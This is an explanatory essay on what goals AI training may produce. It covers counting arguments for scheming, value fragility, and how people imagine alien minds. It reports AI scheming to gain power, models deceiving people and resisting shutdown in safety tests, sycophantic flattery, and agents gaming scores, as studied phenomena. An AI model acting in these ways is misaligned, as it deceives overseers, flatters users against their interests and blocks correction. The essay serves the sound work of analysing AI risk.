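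The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that switching from one programming language to another changes lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but that this amount can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stood for a complete account of what a person wants and how they go about getting it. A language model is somewhat like this, since one sentence can get it to act as a patient maths tutor, while a programmer starting with a bare computer would need to write far more.

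Mindermann and Armstrong show that a machine can't work out what people want just by watching them and finding the simplest explanation of their behavior. Suppose a woman burns her toast. She may have wanted it burnt, and always want exactly what she does. She may want nothing at all and act from habit. Or she may want the opposite of everything she does and be perfectly bad at getting it. All three explanations fit everything she does, and Mindermann and Armstrong argue that they are among the simplest available in any reasonable language. They expect the sensible explanation, that she likes golden toast and forgot about it, to be longer.

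They also argue that an explanation that reverses all her wants is about as short as the sensible one, since it only adds a couple of minus signs. A measure that favours short descriptions would therefore give human values and their exact opposite similar weights.

### The goals that training produces

A wiki entry also titled *Complexity of value* infers from the complexity of human values that a random artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "highly unlikely" to pursue them. Nobody builds AI by choosing each bit of its program at random, though the claim may be true of an AI made that way.

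To predict the goals of real systems, we need to know how often training would produce each one. If a company trained the same model 1,000 times, changing only the random numbers used to start training, and 900 of the models had the goal of gaining their users' approval, that goal would have a weight of 0.9, however long its description was. Nobody has figures like these for advanced systems, because training one is very expensive and researchers can't yet reliably identify a trained model's goals.

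*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) describes an argument by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell that training examples always leave several possible generalizations, so a learner needs some other basis for choosing between them, called its inductive bias. A child who has seen only white swans could conclude that all swans are white or that all swans are white until next Tuesday. Both conclusions fit the swans the child has seen, so the child's preference for the first must come from something else.

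*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a hypothesis from Chris Mingard and his collaborators that training a neural network gives much the same result as drawing random sets of weights until one performs well enough. If so, the likelihood that training produces a given goal is that goal's share of the successful draws, and the path that training takes doesn't matter.

The path seems to matter in evolution. Animals don't have wheels, perhaps because no series of useful steps leads to them. Carlsmith guesses that the path matters in AI training too. He mentions research in which several versions of a language model called BERT, trained on the same data, sometimes generalized very differently. But random draws would also vary, so this variation doesn't show which account is correct.

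Many writers assume that training favours simple solutions, which would make description length a useful substitute for the unknown frequencies. Carlsmith complains that they are often vague about what simplicity means. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, who studies the kind of simplicity that neural networks favour, "would be shocked if it has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity".

### The dispute over counting arguments

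Carlsmith's report is about scheming, in which an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He considers a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins. The model will do well if its goal is to get gold coins or the reward itself. It could do equally well if its goal were to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over the whole future, provided it believed that good results now would bring it more power later. The long-term goals that could turn a model into a schemer far outnumber the few goals that would make it collect coins without scheming. Carlsmith uses the term "strict counting argument" for the inference that training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

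Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict version. He points out that most arrangements of car parts are not a car, yet people build cars. And if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still choose a Mexican one. He also imagines that there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and that each step of training could halve the number of goals that remained. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run might have more than a million.

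This works only if training can distinguish a schemer from an honest model when both earn the same reward. Carlsmith thinks it might, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to deceive people, and training may favour models that avoid unnecessary reasoning. He still gives some weight to a "hazy" counting argument. In this version, a model could become a schemer in so many ways that we should take the possibility seriously unless we have good reason to think training would prevent it.

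Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained to add pairs of numbers with up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers, and the network saw only 992 examples. A network that got every example right could still answer the remaining questions in 19,999 to the power 99,999,008 different ways. Almost all of those ways give mostly wrong answers, yet such networks do learn to add.

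Tom Goldstein and his colleagues produced networks that fail to generalize by rewarding them for doing badly on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on their training data but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training on the same data found a network that scored 98.5 per cent, although there were bad ones close by. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible networks does not show what training will produce, and they put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

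Some readers replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network's weights rather than its possible behaviours, because many settings can produce the same behaviour. In a network with 100 switches, a simple rule that fixes 10 of them leaves 2⁹⁰ possible settings, while a complicated one that fixes 90 leaves only 2¹⁰. Addition is a much simpler rule than a list of millions of arbitrary answers, so far more settings should produce it. Counting settings would then lead us to expect networks that can add.

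One of these readers, Steven Byrnes, argued that counting and simplicity are closely related. The simplest rule that fits the examples of addition is the one people want the network to learn. But a system clever enough to scheme would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so every goal would fit the examples. A preference for simplicity would then select the simplest goal, and Byrnes sees no reason why that should be helpfulness. He accepts that the argument provides almost no evidence about systems that cannot scheme.

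Byrnes's reply explains why networks can learn to add and might still learn the wrong goal, but its conclusion depends on what is simple for neural networks, which nobody knows. Another reader asked what counting goals adds once they are weighted by simplicity, and mentioned an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and it learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new examples. This is encouraging, but that agent couldn't scheme, and a scheming agent would have collected the coin wherever the researchers put it.

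Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a precise goal hidden behind its behaviour. A frog snaps at flies, but it would do just as well by snapping at small black dots if most of the dots around it were flies. They think there is no exact answer to which of these the frog is aiming at, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behaved well in the situations they were likely to meet. If they are right, counting the goals that could lie behind the same behaviour makes little sense. But two frogs that behave identically in a pond might behave differently when someone throws a black bead past them. So we can worry about how an AI will behave in situations unlike its training without believing that it has a hidden goal.

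### When nobody knows the odds

Strict counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. This works for dice because manufacturers make them so that each face is equally likely to come up. Elsewhere, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Belrose and Pope point out that any event would have a 50 per cent chance if we counted only two possibilities, that it happens and that it doesn't.

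*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. The puzzle is to find how likely a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- If you pick the two ends of the chord at random, the chance is 1/3. Starting from one corner of the triangle, the chord has to end on the third of the circle between the other two corners.
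- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the chance is 1/2, because the point has to be in the half nearer the centre.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle to be the middle of the chord, the chance is 1/4. The point has to lie within a smaller circle that has half the radius and so a quarter of the area.

We can pick a chord of a circle at random in several ways. Each method gives equal weight to all its possibilities, and none is the correct one. The same is true of picking a goal at random. We could choose random utilities, random programs or random network weights, and each method would make different goals common. Our ignorance about AI gives us no reason to prefer one of these methods.

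One commenter on the post argued that almost any method would make friendly goals rare unless someone deliberately built a lot of specific information into it. The post's author answered that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, because it treats the methods as equally likely when we should be trying to find out which one resembles training. The author added that, of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution easily produces intelligent animals with legs. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges similarly compares counting arguments to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins to have evolved.

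But animals have legs because legs help them find food and escape from predators, and the commenter is right that human-like goals would need a cause too. If a full description of human values took 1,000 bytes, Arbital's illustrative figure, the chance of getting it right by tossing a coin for each bit would be one in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. A system that shared our values would almost certainly have got them from us, or from a history very like ours. We therefore shouldn't assume that a machine has human-like goals unless we can say what would have caused them. The obvious candidates for a language model are human writing and people's judgements of its replies, but there are none for a system that had learned only by playing Go against itself.

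Any particular strange goal needs a cause too. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins because their training had rewarded metaphors about creatures, and nobody could have predicted goblins by counting possible habits. Arguing only that a machine's goals will differ from ours is much easier, because it doesn't require predicting which goals the machine will have. But estimating how likely that difference is still requires knowing something about how people will train the machine.

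## What goals close to human ones, or wholly alien ones, would be worth to humans

An AI whose goals differ from ours might still create a future we would be glad of. People live happily among neighbours with other religions and tastes, and parents often admire children whose values puzzle them. But some writers on AI risk think small differences would matter far more in a very powerful AI. They argue that a world optimized hard for goals slightly different from ours would be worth almost nothing by our standards, a claim they call value fragility.

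### Losing a single value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky made the best-known case that a mind with nearly human values could still create a future worth little to humans. He imagined a mind that had almost every human value but didn't dislike repetition. It might work out the best possible experience and then replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would be dull and pointless. He also doesn't expect boredom to reappear by itself, since an agent can explore efficiently without it.

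Yudkowsky gave two similar examples. A mind might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether anything real lay behind them, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. Another might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, and fill the future with machinery that felt nothing. He said he wasn't sure the second case was possible. He claimed that more than one loss of this kind would be disastrous, but not that all of them would be.

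These examples assume that the things people value depend on one another. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, each with a score from 0 to 1. Losing one ingredient removes a tenth of the future's value if the scores are added, but all of it if they are multiplied. Consciousness is plausibly like a multiplied score, because a friendship seems worth little if neither friend feels anything.

It is less clear whether a good future needs variety. If a billion people each lived the same wonderful day once, none of them would be bored, and someone who cared mainly about happiness would think it an excellent future. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith says that several of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experiences, or a happy life inside a simulation. He suspects that by Yudkowsky's standards these friends' values would ruin the future too.

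### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical reason, missing from Yudkowsky's examples, why an agent would destroy things it doesn't value instead of ignoring them. In their model, a human cares about several features of the world, all competing for the same limited resources, and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. They proved that if the robot's efforts settle into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at the lowest level it can reach. At any higher level, the robot could still shift resources from that feature to the ones in its objective.

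Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four things, but two are enough to explain the result. Suppose the designers want to maximize *r* + *w*, where *r* is advertising revenue and *w* is users' well-being. Users' attention is limited, so *r*² + *w*² cannot exceed 100, and neither *r* nor *w* can fall below 0. The site starts with *r* = 2 and *w* at about 9.8, for a total of about 11.8.

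Suppose an algorithm steadily increases revenue and wastes nothing. The total first rises to about 14.1, when *r* and *w* are both about 7.1, then falls to 10, when *r* = 10 and *w* = 0. It drops below its starting level only after revenue passes 9.8, so the designers could be pleased with the algorithm almost until the end.

In this example, the designers lose less than a third of what they could have had. For the loss to be catastrophic, the omitted good must be able to fall very far, and each exchange must be worse than the last. Suppose the algorithm can always gain a unit of revenue by giving up a unit of well-being. The first unit of each is worth 1, but each further unit of revenue is worth half as much as the last, and each further unit of well-being lost is worth twice as much as the last. After ten exchanges, the designers have gained just under 2 and lost 1,023.

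Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general condition is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. When that is true, a robot pursuing any fixed objective that omits something the human values will eventually make the human arbitrarily badly off, whatever method it uses, provided at least one omitted good can fall far enough.

This result concerns omissions, but a small mistake about how much each good matters can be harmless. If the algorithm in the first example maximized 1.1*r* + *w*, giving revenue a tenth too much weight, it would stop at about *r* = 7.4 and *w* = 6.7. The designers would lose only about 0.1 per cent of the best possible total. Carlsmith mentions a related criticism by the researcher Katja Grace, who noted that Yudkowsky's examples are all quite specific kinds of small difference.

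Yudkowsky thinks that other small errors, such as a slightly wrong definition of happiness, would be just as bad. The usual argument is that two measures can agree in familiar cases but differ in extreme ones. Laughter is a fair guide to how funny a comedian is, but someone who wanted as much laughter as possible would play a recording of it through a loudspeaker. A superintelligence could consider far stranger possibilities, so the future that scored highest on its measure might be no better by ours than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously but has not seen anyone work it out rigorously. A rigorous version would have to explain which errors make the outcome worthless and which, like overvaluing revenue by a tenth, make it only slightly worse.

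Yudkowsky now relies less on near misses. In a recent comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that today's methods are too crude to produce an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not music. He expects an AI's goals to look roughly right in training but to be best satisfied by something very different from what its developers hoped for.

### Descendants whose values change

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument proves far too much. As he summarizes it, we can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want later, and joyful or otherwise valuable minds are rare, so future AIs will probably contain little of value. Hanson replies that selection and training will also change our biological descendants, so by the same reasoning we should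 expect them to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker than themselves.

Some people answered Hanson that AIs would change much faster. He thinks culture changes people's values fairly fast too, and he doesn't see why calendar years should matter rather than how much the creatures experience. Others said human desires are harder to reshape than an AI's, but he considers people quite pliable.

A commenter on the review compared good futures to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, and random changes to an engine's design will ruin it, but skilled engineers can improve it. Our descendants could likewise become very different from us and still have good lives, provided that people who care about good lives guide the changes.

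This is a good answer for deliberate changes, but nobody planned most of the changes in human values over the past thousand years, and few people think the result is worthless. Throughout those changes, each generation had human brains and grew up among humans, so people went on enjoying company and disliking pain. Hanson is therefore right that unguided change needn't be ruinous, but human history gives us little reason to expect the same of a mind without a human brain and upbringing. If our descendants redesigned their own brains without much thought, we might also have as much reason to worry about them as about AIs.

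### Whether humans are as dangerous to one another

Carlsmith asks the same kind of question about people alive today. If any slight difference in values is disastrous under extreme optimization, most humans should regard one another much as they regard a paperclip-maximizing AI. For example, classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. The two might give to the same charities all their lives, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

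Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that you are a danger to yourself, since reading a book or falling in love could change your values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, but presents it as a reason to look for what the simple argument leaves out. He thinks a great many people would create something far better than paperclips.

One reason to trust other people's values more than an AI's is that people might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, though Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. A better reason is that AIs differ from us much more than we differ from one another, but accepting it means giving up the claim that any difference in values is fatal. Even a future under human control could fall well short of what is possible. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) separates avoiding roughly worthless futures, such as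 extinction, from making the future truly great if we survive.

Another answer is that people can rarely act on their values without limit. We don't know what our neighbours would do with absolute power, and courts, elections and rivals make it unlikely that any of them will get it. Carlsmith therefore sees the danger from AI as partly a problem of the balance of power. But he doesn't think that dividing power among several AIs would be enough. A universe shared by AIs that make paperclips, staples and drawing pins might be no better for us than one full of paperclips, unless someone who cared about other things had enough power to protect them.

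A commenter on his essay argued that adding powerful agents with different values isn't always bad for those already here. Every birth adds someone whose values differ from yours and slightly reduces your share of the world's power, but the commenter doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. This is a fair point about agents of roughly equal power, who can trade with us and have reason to keep the peace, but it is less comforting when AIs hold nearly all the power and need nothing from us.

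Some values aren't fragile in this way. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering has nothing to regret in a galaxy of paperclips, because paperclips don't suffer. And an AI that cared even a little about how things went by other people's standards might leave them room to live as they liked. Carlsmith mentions both exceptions, though he has some sympathy with the worry that the right sort of kindness may also be hard to get exactly right.

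### Agents that do not need exactly the right values

Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI would need almost exactly the right values to optimize the whole long-term future well without letting anyone correct it. He thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which he expects to require much less precision.

Carlsmith compares two tasks for an image system. To pick out photographs of cats, the system needs a concept of a cat that gives the right answer for the photographs it receives. To make the most cat-like image possible, it has to search for whatever fits its concept best, so any flaw in the concept can end up in the image. He thinks refusing to seize power is more like picking out cats. Two people can disagree about white lies and still both refuse to commit fraud. Similarly, an AI might care about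 "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If the AI uses schmonesty only to rule out actions, it will be safe as long as schmonesty and honesty agree in the dangerous situations it meets.

Customers will want AIs that can work for years toward results such as a profitable business. An AI with that task and a rule against lying might look for a way to gain power without lying, and the better it is at planning, the more ways it will find. Carlsmith considers this a serious problem, but a different one from an AI having a slightly wrong idea of the perfect future. He has seen arguments that slightly wrong long-term goals would be ruinous, but no similar argument that slightly wrong rules would usually lead an AI to seize power.

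The mathematical model partly supports him. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the human can keep gaining by repeatedly revising the robot's objective to include the goods that matter most at the time. Once well-being became scarce, for example, the website's designers would add it to the objective. This requires a robot that doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can respond, and doesn't stop them from changing its objective. The robot could also avoid the harm by keeping every omitted good at its present level, but it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed.

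The last of those requirements, that the robot accept changes to its objective, is the most disputed. Carlsmith thinks developers have a reasonable chance of meeting it in AIs of intermediate ability, whose options they can still restrict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligences with strange motives to accept such changes.

### Whether alien purposes could have worth of their own

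Some people think it is parochial to judge the future by human standards. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all. He called it "kind of arrogant" to think our form should last for ever. The supplement also cites a *New York Times* report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life.

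Yudkowsky and Soares partly share this outlook. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky wrote that success would look like a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible aims and life stories he could never understand. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would welcome minds with nothing like a human body or human values, and that freezing today's values for ever would be dystopian. But they argue that such a galaxy won't arise by default, because somebody has to want other kinds of mind to flourish and most possible minds wouldn't want that. So people who hope for a varied future can't safely give all power to a mind that would leave no room for anyone else. Killing everyone now alive would also be terrible, whatever came afterwards.

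Soares wrote a parable for people who think an AI with complicated goals would at least make something interesting. An engineer is comforted that the AI's values won't be simple. The AI then burns every living thing for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. No two puppets ever say the same thing, so the shows are complex in the technical sense, but nobody is watching. Even the AI had itself dismantled when unfeeling machines could put on more shows without it.

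In 2022, Soares gave his colleague Rob Bensinger rough odds for some possible futures. If humans somehow never built superintelligence, he put the chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower them at 50 per cent, that an AI built by aliens would at 30 per cent, and that humans would keep control of their part of the universe at 20 per cent. He still expected a future run by a random alien species to be much better than one run by a misaligned AI, because evolution would probably have given the aliens more in common with us. He gave less than half a per cent to a future in which something deliberately produced the opposite of what humans value. Soares called his numbers off-the-cuff, and they are his opinion, since nobody has data on these questions.

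Hanson disagrees with him most directly about joy, which Hanson thinks is probably common among minds. This may be right if pleasure and pain are simple ways to learn from rewards, since very different creatures have to do that. But an AI that felt joy might not spread it. If it wanted only paperclips, it could fill the galaxy with them and be the only happy mind there. The galaxy would be full of worthwhile lives only if the machines that did the work were also conscious and their experiences were more good than bad. We could expect them to be conscious if conscious machines did the work better or with fewer resources than unfeeling ones.

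Soares's pessimism requires roughly the opposite assumption, that unfeeling machines can plan and build with no more resources than conscious ones need. Nobody yet knows whether they can, but if so, an AI that places no value on experience has no reason to create any.

People disagree about what makes a future worthwhile. Someone who thinks it is good for any agent to get what it wants, even if it feels nothing, could find some value in a universe of paperclips. Someone who thinks pleasure is enough would be content with a trillion machines enjoying the same moment forever, which Yudkowsky would count as a disaster.

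## How well people imagine minds unlike their own

Soares and Yudkowsky had to imagine what a very strange mind would want in order to describe a universe of puppet shows or of endlessly repeated bliss. Anyone who thinks about the goals of future AI has to do the same, so it matters how good people are at it. Psychologists have studied how people invent creatures and why they see human motives in things that may not have any. We can also compare old stories and forecasts about AI with the systems that companies later built.

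### Animals from other planets

In experiments published in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked students to draw and describe animals that might live on a distant planet. Most drawings had features typical of animals on Earth, such as eyes, legs and matching left and right sides. Ward called this "structured imagination" because people's knowledge of a category structures the new members they invent.

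A later round of the experiments had similar results. Seventy-one American students imagined a planet very different from Earth, drew an animal they might meet there and labelled its parts. Of these animals, 91 per cent were symmetrical, 97 per cent had at least one ordinary limb, such as a leg, wing or fin, and 99 per cent had at least one ordinary sense organ. The students then wrote down what had influenced them. Forty-five named particular animals from Earth, and their drawings averaged 3.2 on a seven-point scale of originality, compared with 4.3 for the rest.

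The students tended to start from whatever came to mind most easily. When 30 other students each listed 20 animals, the animals they listed most often were generally those that had served as models for aliens. Humans were the exception. Only one of the 30 listed them, but 12 of the 71 had based their alien on a human, more than on any other species.

Changing the instructions helped a little. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* (Dennis and Little, 2017) reports that students drew more unusual creatures when Ward and a colleague asked for animals wildly different from those on Earth. The drawings varied most when the instructions asked for a "living thing" instead of an animal, and many of these lacked the standard features. But a restriction that seems to rule out familiar models may not stop people from using them. In an experiment on tools, students who had to design one for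 an intelligent species with no limbs relied on familiar tools about as often as students without this restriction (72 and 64 per cent, respectively). They often replaced the handle with a mouthpiece or a harness.

Dennis and Little object that the instructions in such experiments can themselves remind people of familiar things, since anyone who reads the word "animal" will think of animals they know. They showed 113 Australian students groups of four coloured blobs and asked them to draw another member of each group. Most of the time, the students copied one of the blobs. Those who had to explain their thinking before and while drawing gave more imaginative answers, though copying was still their main strategy.

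Other researchers have found similar results with other groups. In *Creative Cognition*, Birdsell (2019) reports on 25 drawings from a writing class at a Japanese university, in which 88 per cent of the creatures had eyes and 72 per cent had legs. A fifth had unusual shapes, but one of these, a chocolate bar, still had eyes, arms and legs. *How to build a hybrid* reports that art and design students also followed regular patterns when they drew 356 combinations of familiar objects.

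The students could still be right about aliens. Eyes are useful wherever there is light, and an animal that moves forwards may do better if its two sides match. The experiments show where people's ideas come from, which is a reason to doubt that those ideas are as varied as they seem, but there are no known aliens to compare them with.

They also concerned bodies, not motives. People might be worse at inventing motives, because they have seen thousands of kinds of animal but know only one kind of mind from the inside. Or they might be better, because a strange motive is easy to put into words. Bostrom needed only a sentence to describe an AI that counts sand, and did not have to work out what it would look like.

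In one experiment, students gave their aliens a more human form if the instructions said that the creatures were intelligent, were emotionally complex or had opposable thumbs. Less distinctively human attributes had a smaller effect. So people probably start from a human being when they imagine an intelligent creature, and they may give it human motives as well as a human form. To test this directly, researchers could ask people to describe what an alien wants, then have judges who don't know which instructions each person received rate how human those wants are.

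Folklore provides some further evidence. Morin (2023) observes that the monsters people invent tend to be both anomalous and predatory. A creature with an impossible body may therefore have a very familiar motive, such as wanting to eat people. But people tell monster stories partly to frighten one another, so they may choose predatory monsters even if they can imagine ones with stranger goals.

### When people see human motives

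Bostrom gives the example of someone complaining that a vending machine is "taking a long time to think about my hot chocolate". Such talk is usually harmless, but he warns that people can credit very simple programs with real understanding. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people attribute human characteristics, motives or feelings to nonhuman things.

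The first of their theory's three parts is about knowledge. People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge when something reminds them of a person. *Are you looking at me*, an article from Epley's business school, Chicago Booth, explains that eyes or a voice can be enough to prompt this. An engineer who knows that the vending machine has a faulty heater has a better explanation for the delay and doesn't need to guess what the machine is thinking.

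People also want to understand and predict the things around them, and human motives are a ready explanation. In five studies, reported in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues found that people were more likely to attribute a mind to something nonhuman when it seemed unpredictable. For example, a car that starts only on some mornings is more likely to seem moody than one that starts every morning.

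Finally, people want company, so a lonely person has more reason than someone with many friends to treat a pet or a gadget as a companion. According to *Social Cognition Unbound*, these three factors appear to account for a significant amount of the variation in how far people attribute human characteristics to other things.

A chatbot gives people all three reasons, since it talks, often surprises its users and is always available. We would therefore expect many people to see human motives in it whether or not it had any. But the theory doesn't show whether these attributions are correct. We use the same knowledge of ourselves to work out what our friends want, and we are often right. That knowledge may also be a fair guide to a system that learned from human writing, and a much poorer one to a system that learned only by playing Go.

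Technical knowledge can also lead people to conclude too quickly that a model can't have goals. A model's replies come from billions of adjusted numbers, but that doesn't show that it has no goals, just as explaining anger in terms of brain cells doesn't show that nobody is ever angry.

### The monster on the magazine cover

Early science fiction magazines often had a cover on which a monster with bulging eyes carried off a woman in a torn dress. In Read the Sequences' *Mind Projection Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asks why an alien with a completely different evolutionary history would desire a human woman. (He also notes that the monsters never went after men in torn shirts.)

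Bostrom quotes this example to show how readily people give human motives to other minds. Yudkowsky's own explanation is slightly different. He thinks the artist never considered the monster's mind, rather than reasoning that all minds are alike and that the monster must therefore have human tastes. The woman looked attractive, as if attractiveness were a property like her height, so it seemed natural that a monster would be attracted to her. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this kind of error the "mind projection fallacy", in which people mistake a feature of their own minds for a feature of the world.

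The two errors have different remedies. Someone who assumes that aliens feel as we do needs to learn how different minds can be, whereas someone who makes the artist's mistake may already know that and only need to ask who would find the woman attractive. Yudkowsky mentions a comic novel that makes the point by reversing the picture. In it, human visitors to a planet of intelligent insects see a film advertisement in which a human carries off a bug in a delicate chiffon dress.

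People may make the same mistake when they expect a clever machine to notice that counting sand is pointless. "Pointless" may describe only how people feel about counting sand, not the activity itself. A moral realist will answer that some activities are more worthwhile than others, regardless of how anyone feels. The magazine cover example can't settle that dispute, because nearly everyone agrees that attractiveness depends on the observer, while realists deny that value does.

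The cover is also weak evidence of what its artist believed. He had to sell magazines, mostly to men and boys, and could have known that a giant insect would have no interest in the woman. The same caution applies to most fictional aliens. In *Humans in Funny Suits* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky makes fun of television aliens that look like people with a little make-up. But Lichfield, Adams and Brooks (2016) point out that writers often use such aliens as deliberate stand-ins for humans, to explore friendship, loyalty or leadership. A writer who uses aliens to discuss prejudice between groups of people has no reason to make them incomprehensible.

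### What stories and forecasts expected

People have told stories about artificial servants for nearly three thousand years. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* mentions the golden women in the *Iliad* who help the god Hephaestus in his forge, and the artificial workers in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* who rebel against their masters. The play gave us the word "robot".

Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They sorted some of the main hopes and fears into four pairs:

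- People hope that AI will let them live much longer, and fear that they will lose their identity in the process.
- They hope for a life without work, and fear becoming redundant.
- They hope that machines will fulfil their desires, and fear that people will no longer need one another.
- They hope to gain power over others, and fear that the machines will turn against them.

In each pair, whether people get what they hope for or what they fear depends on who is in control. For example, a machine that can do your job gives you time off if you own it, but may leave you unemployed if your employer owns it.

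Strikingly, only the fear of an uprising is mainly about what machines might want. The other hopes and fears concern what people want from machines or might lose because of them. The small number of categories is less striking, because sorting 300 works into groups will produce far fewer groups than works, and two stories in the same group could still describe very different minds.

Daily Friend's *Sci-fi grokked AI when your grandpa was still young* (2026) argues that today's debates about AI are not new, because science fiction had already dealt with machine consciousness, lost jobs and machines that run amok. Science fiction did cover these subjects, but we have to look at particular fictional machines to find out whether writers also foresaw the motives of AI.

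Science fiction writers made some very good guesses about how AI would behave. In Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot that must not harm people finds that the truth often hurts them, so it tells each of them what they want to hear. Many language models flatter their users for the rather similar reason that their training rewarded replies people liked. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL turns on the crew, who plan to disconnect it. Arthur C. Clarke's novel traces HAL's breakdown to a conflict between its commitment to truth and its orders to conceal the mission's purpose. Models in safety tests have also deceived people and resisted shutdown, in some cases apparently just to finish a task.

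The forecasters had successes too. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should make sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. AI agents that get high scores without doing the intended work are a good example of what worried him. Before modern language models existed, Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that many different goals would give an agent reasons to avoid being switched off.

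Other expectations now look wrong, at least for language models. Fictional machines were often brilliant at logic and bad at feelings. The android Data, introduced in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1987, could calculate almost instantly but struggled to understand jokes. Early chatbots based on language models were nearly the reverse, able to write a tender condolence letter but liable to get a long multiplication wrong. Čapek's robots want to be masters, while the typical chatbot is so inclined to please users that its developers have to train it to disagree.

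Bostrom was partly right about how an AI could acquire human-like motives. In 2012, he suggested that a machine might inherit them from a person if engineers made it by copying a human brain in detail. Language models instead picked up much of their human-like behaviour from text, a route he did not discuss. His prediction that simple goals would be easier to build than human-like ones has not fitted language models well. Few earlier writers seem to have imagined a system that could play a kindly tutor and a murderer equally well, and whose goals might belong to the character it was playing.

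Matches between fiction and real machines are a poor measure of how well writers predict, because writers have invented a great many machines and we remember the ones that resemble what came later. The stories may also have caused some of the matches. Language models learned from text that included plenty of science fiction, so a model that resists being switched off may be imitating HAL, in which case Clarke helped to cause the behaviour he seemed to predict.

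Language models are also an easy test of human imagination, because they learned from human writing. Even if people can partly predict how language models behave, they may do much worse with a system that didn't learn from humans. In a fairer test, people would write down what they expected a new kind of system to do in unfamiliar situations before anyone ran it, then compare their predictions with what it did.

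### Whether paperclips are a good example

Ward's students started from the animals that came to mind most easily, and philosophers may choose their examples in a similar way. Bostrom writes that one can "easily conceive" of an AI whose only goal is to count sand, calculate digits of π or make paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares use tiny titanium cubes as their example. A reader can understand these goals at once, but for that reason they may be a poor sample of the goals a machine could have.

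Each of the examples people usually remember is a single, unchanging goal that fits into a few words, uses concepts people already have, and lets the agent count its successes one by one. If we give every possible goal equal weight, most have none of these features. Arbital's agent that cares about a scrambled fingerprint of the whole universe is closer to typical by that measure, but people hardly ever remember that example.

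*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that the paperclip-maker "is not alien enough", and that it is another of the gods people have always tended to invent, with unlimited power and petty concerns. The essay accepts that an intelligent agent need not share human values, as the example shows, but objects that the example also encourages readers to assume that a simple goal would survive while the agent rebuilt its whole understanding of the world.

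Defenders can reply that the paperclip-maker was only meant to refute the claim that every highly intelligent being would care about human welfare, and that a single possible exception is enough to do so. A simple example serves this purpose better than a realistic one, because nobody can object that they don't understand it.

This is a good defence of the example as part of an argument, but examples also affect what people expect. Someone who has heard about paperclips a hundred times may come to think that future likely because it is so easy to picture. Many people instead find the paperclip story silly and conclude that AI could not have dangerous goals, although the story's silliness is no evidence about less silly goals.

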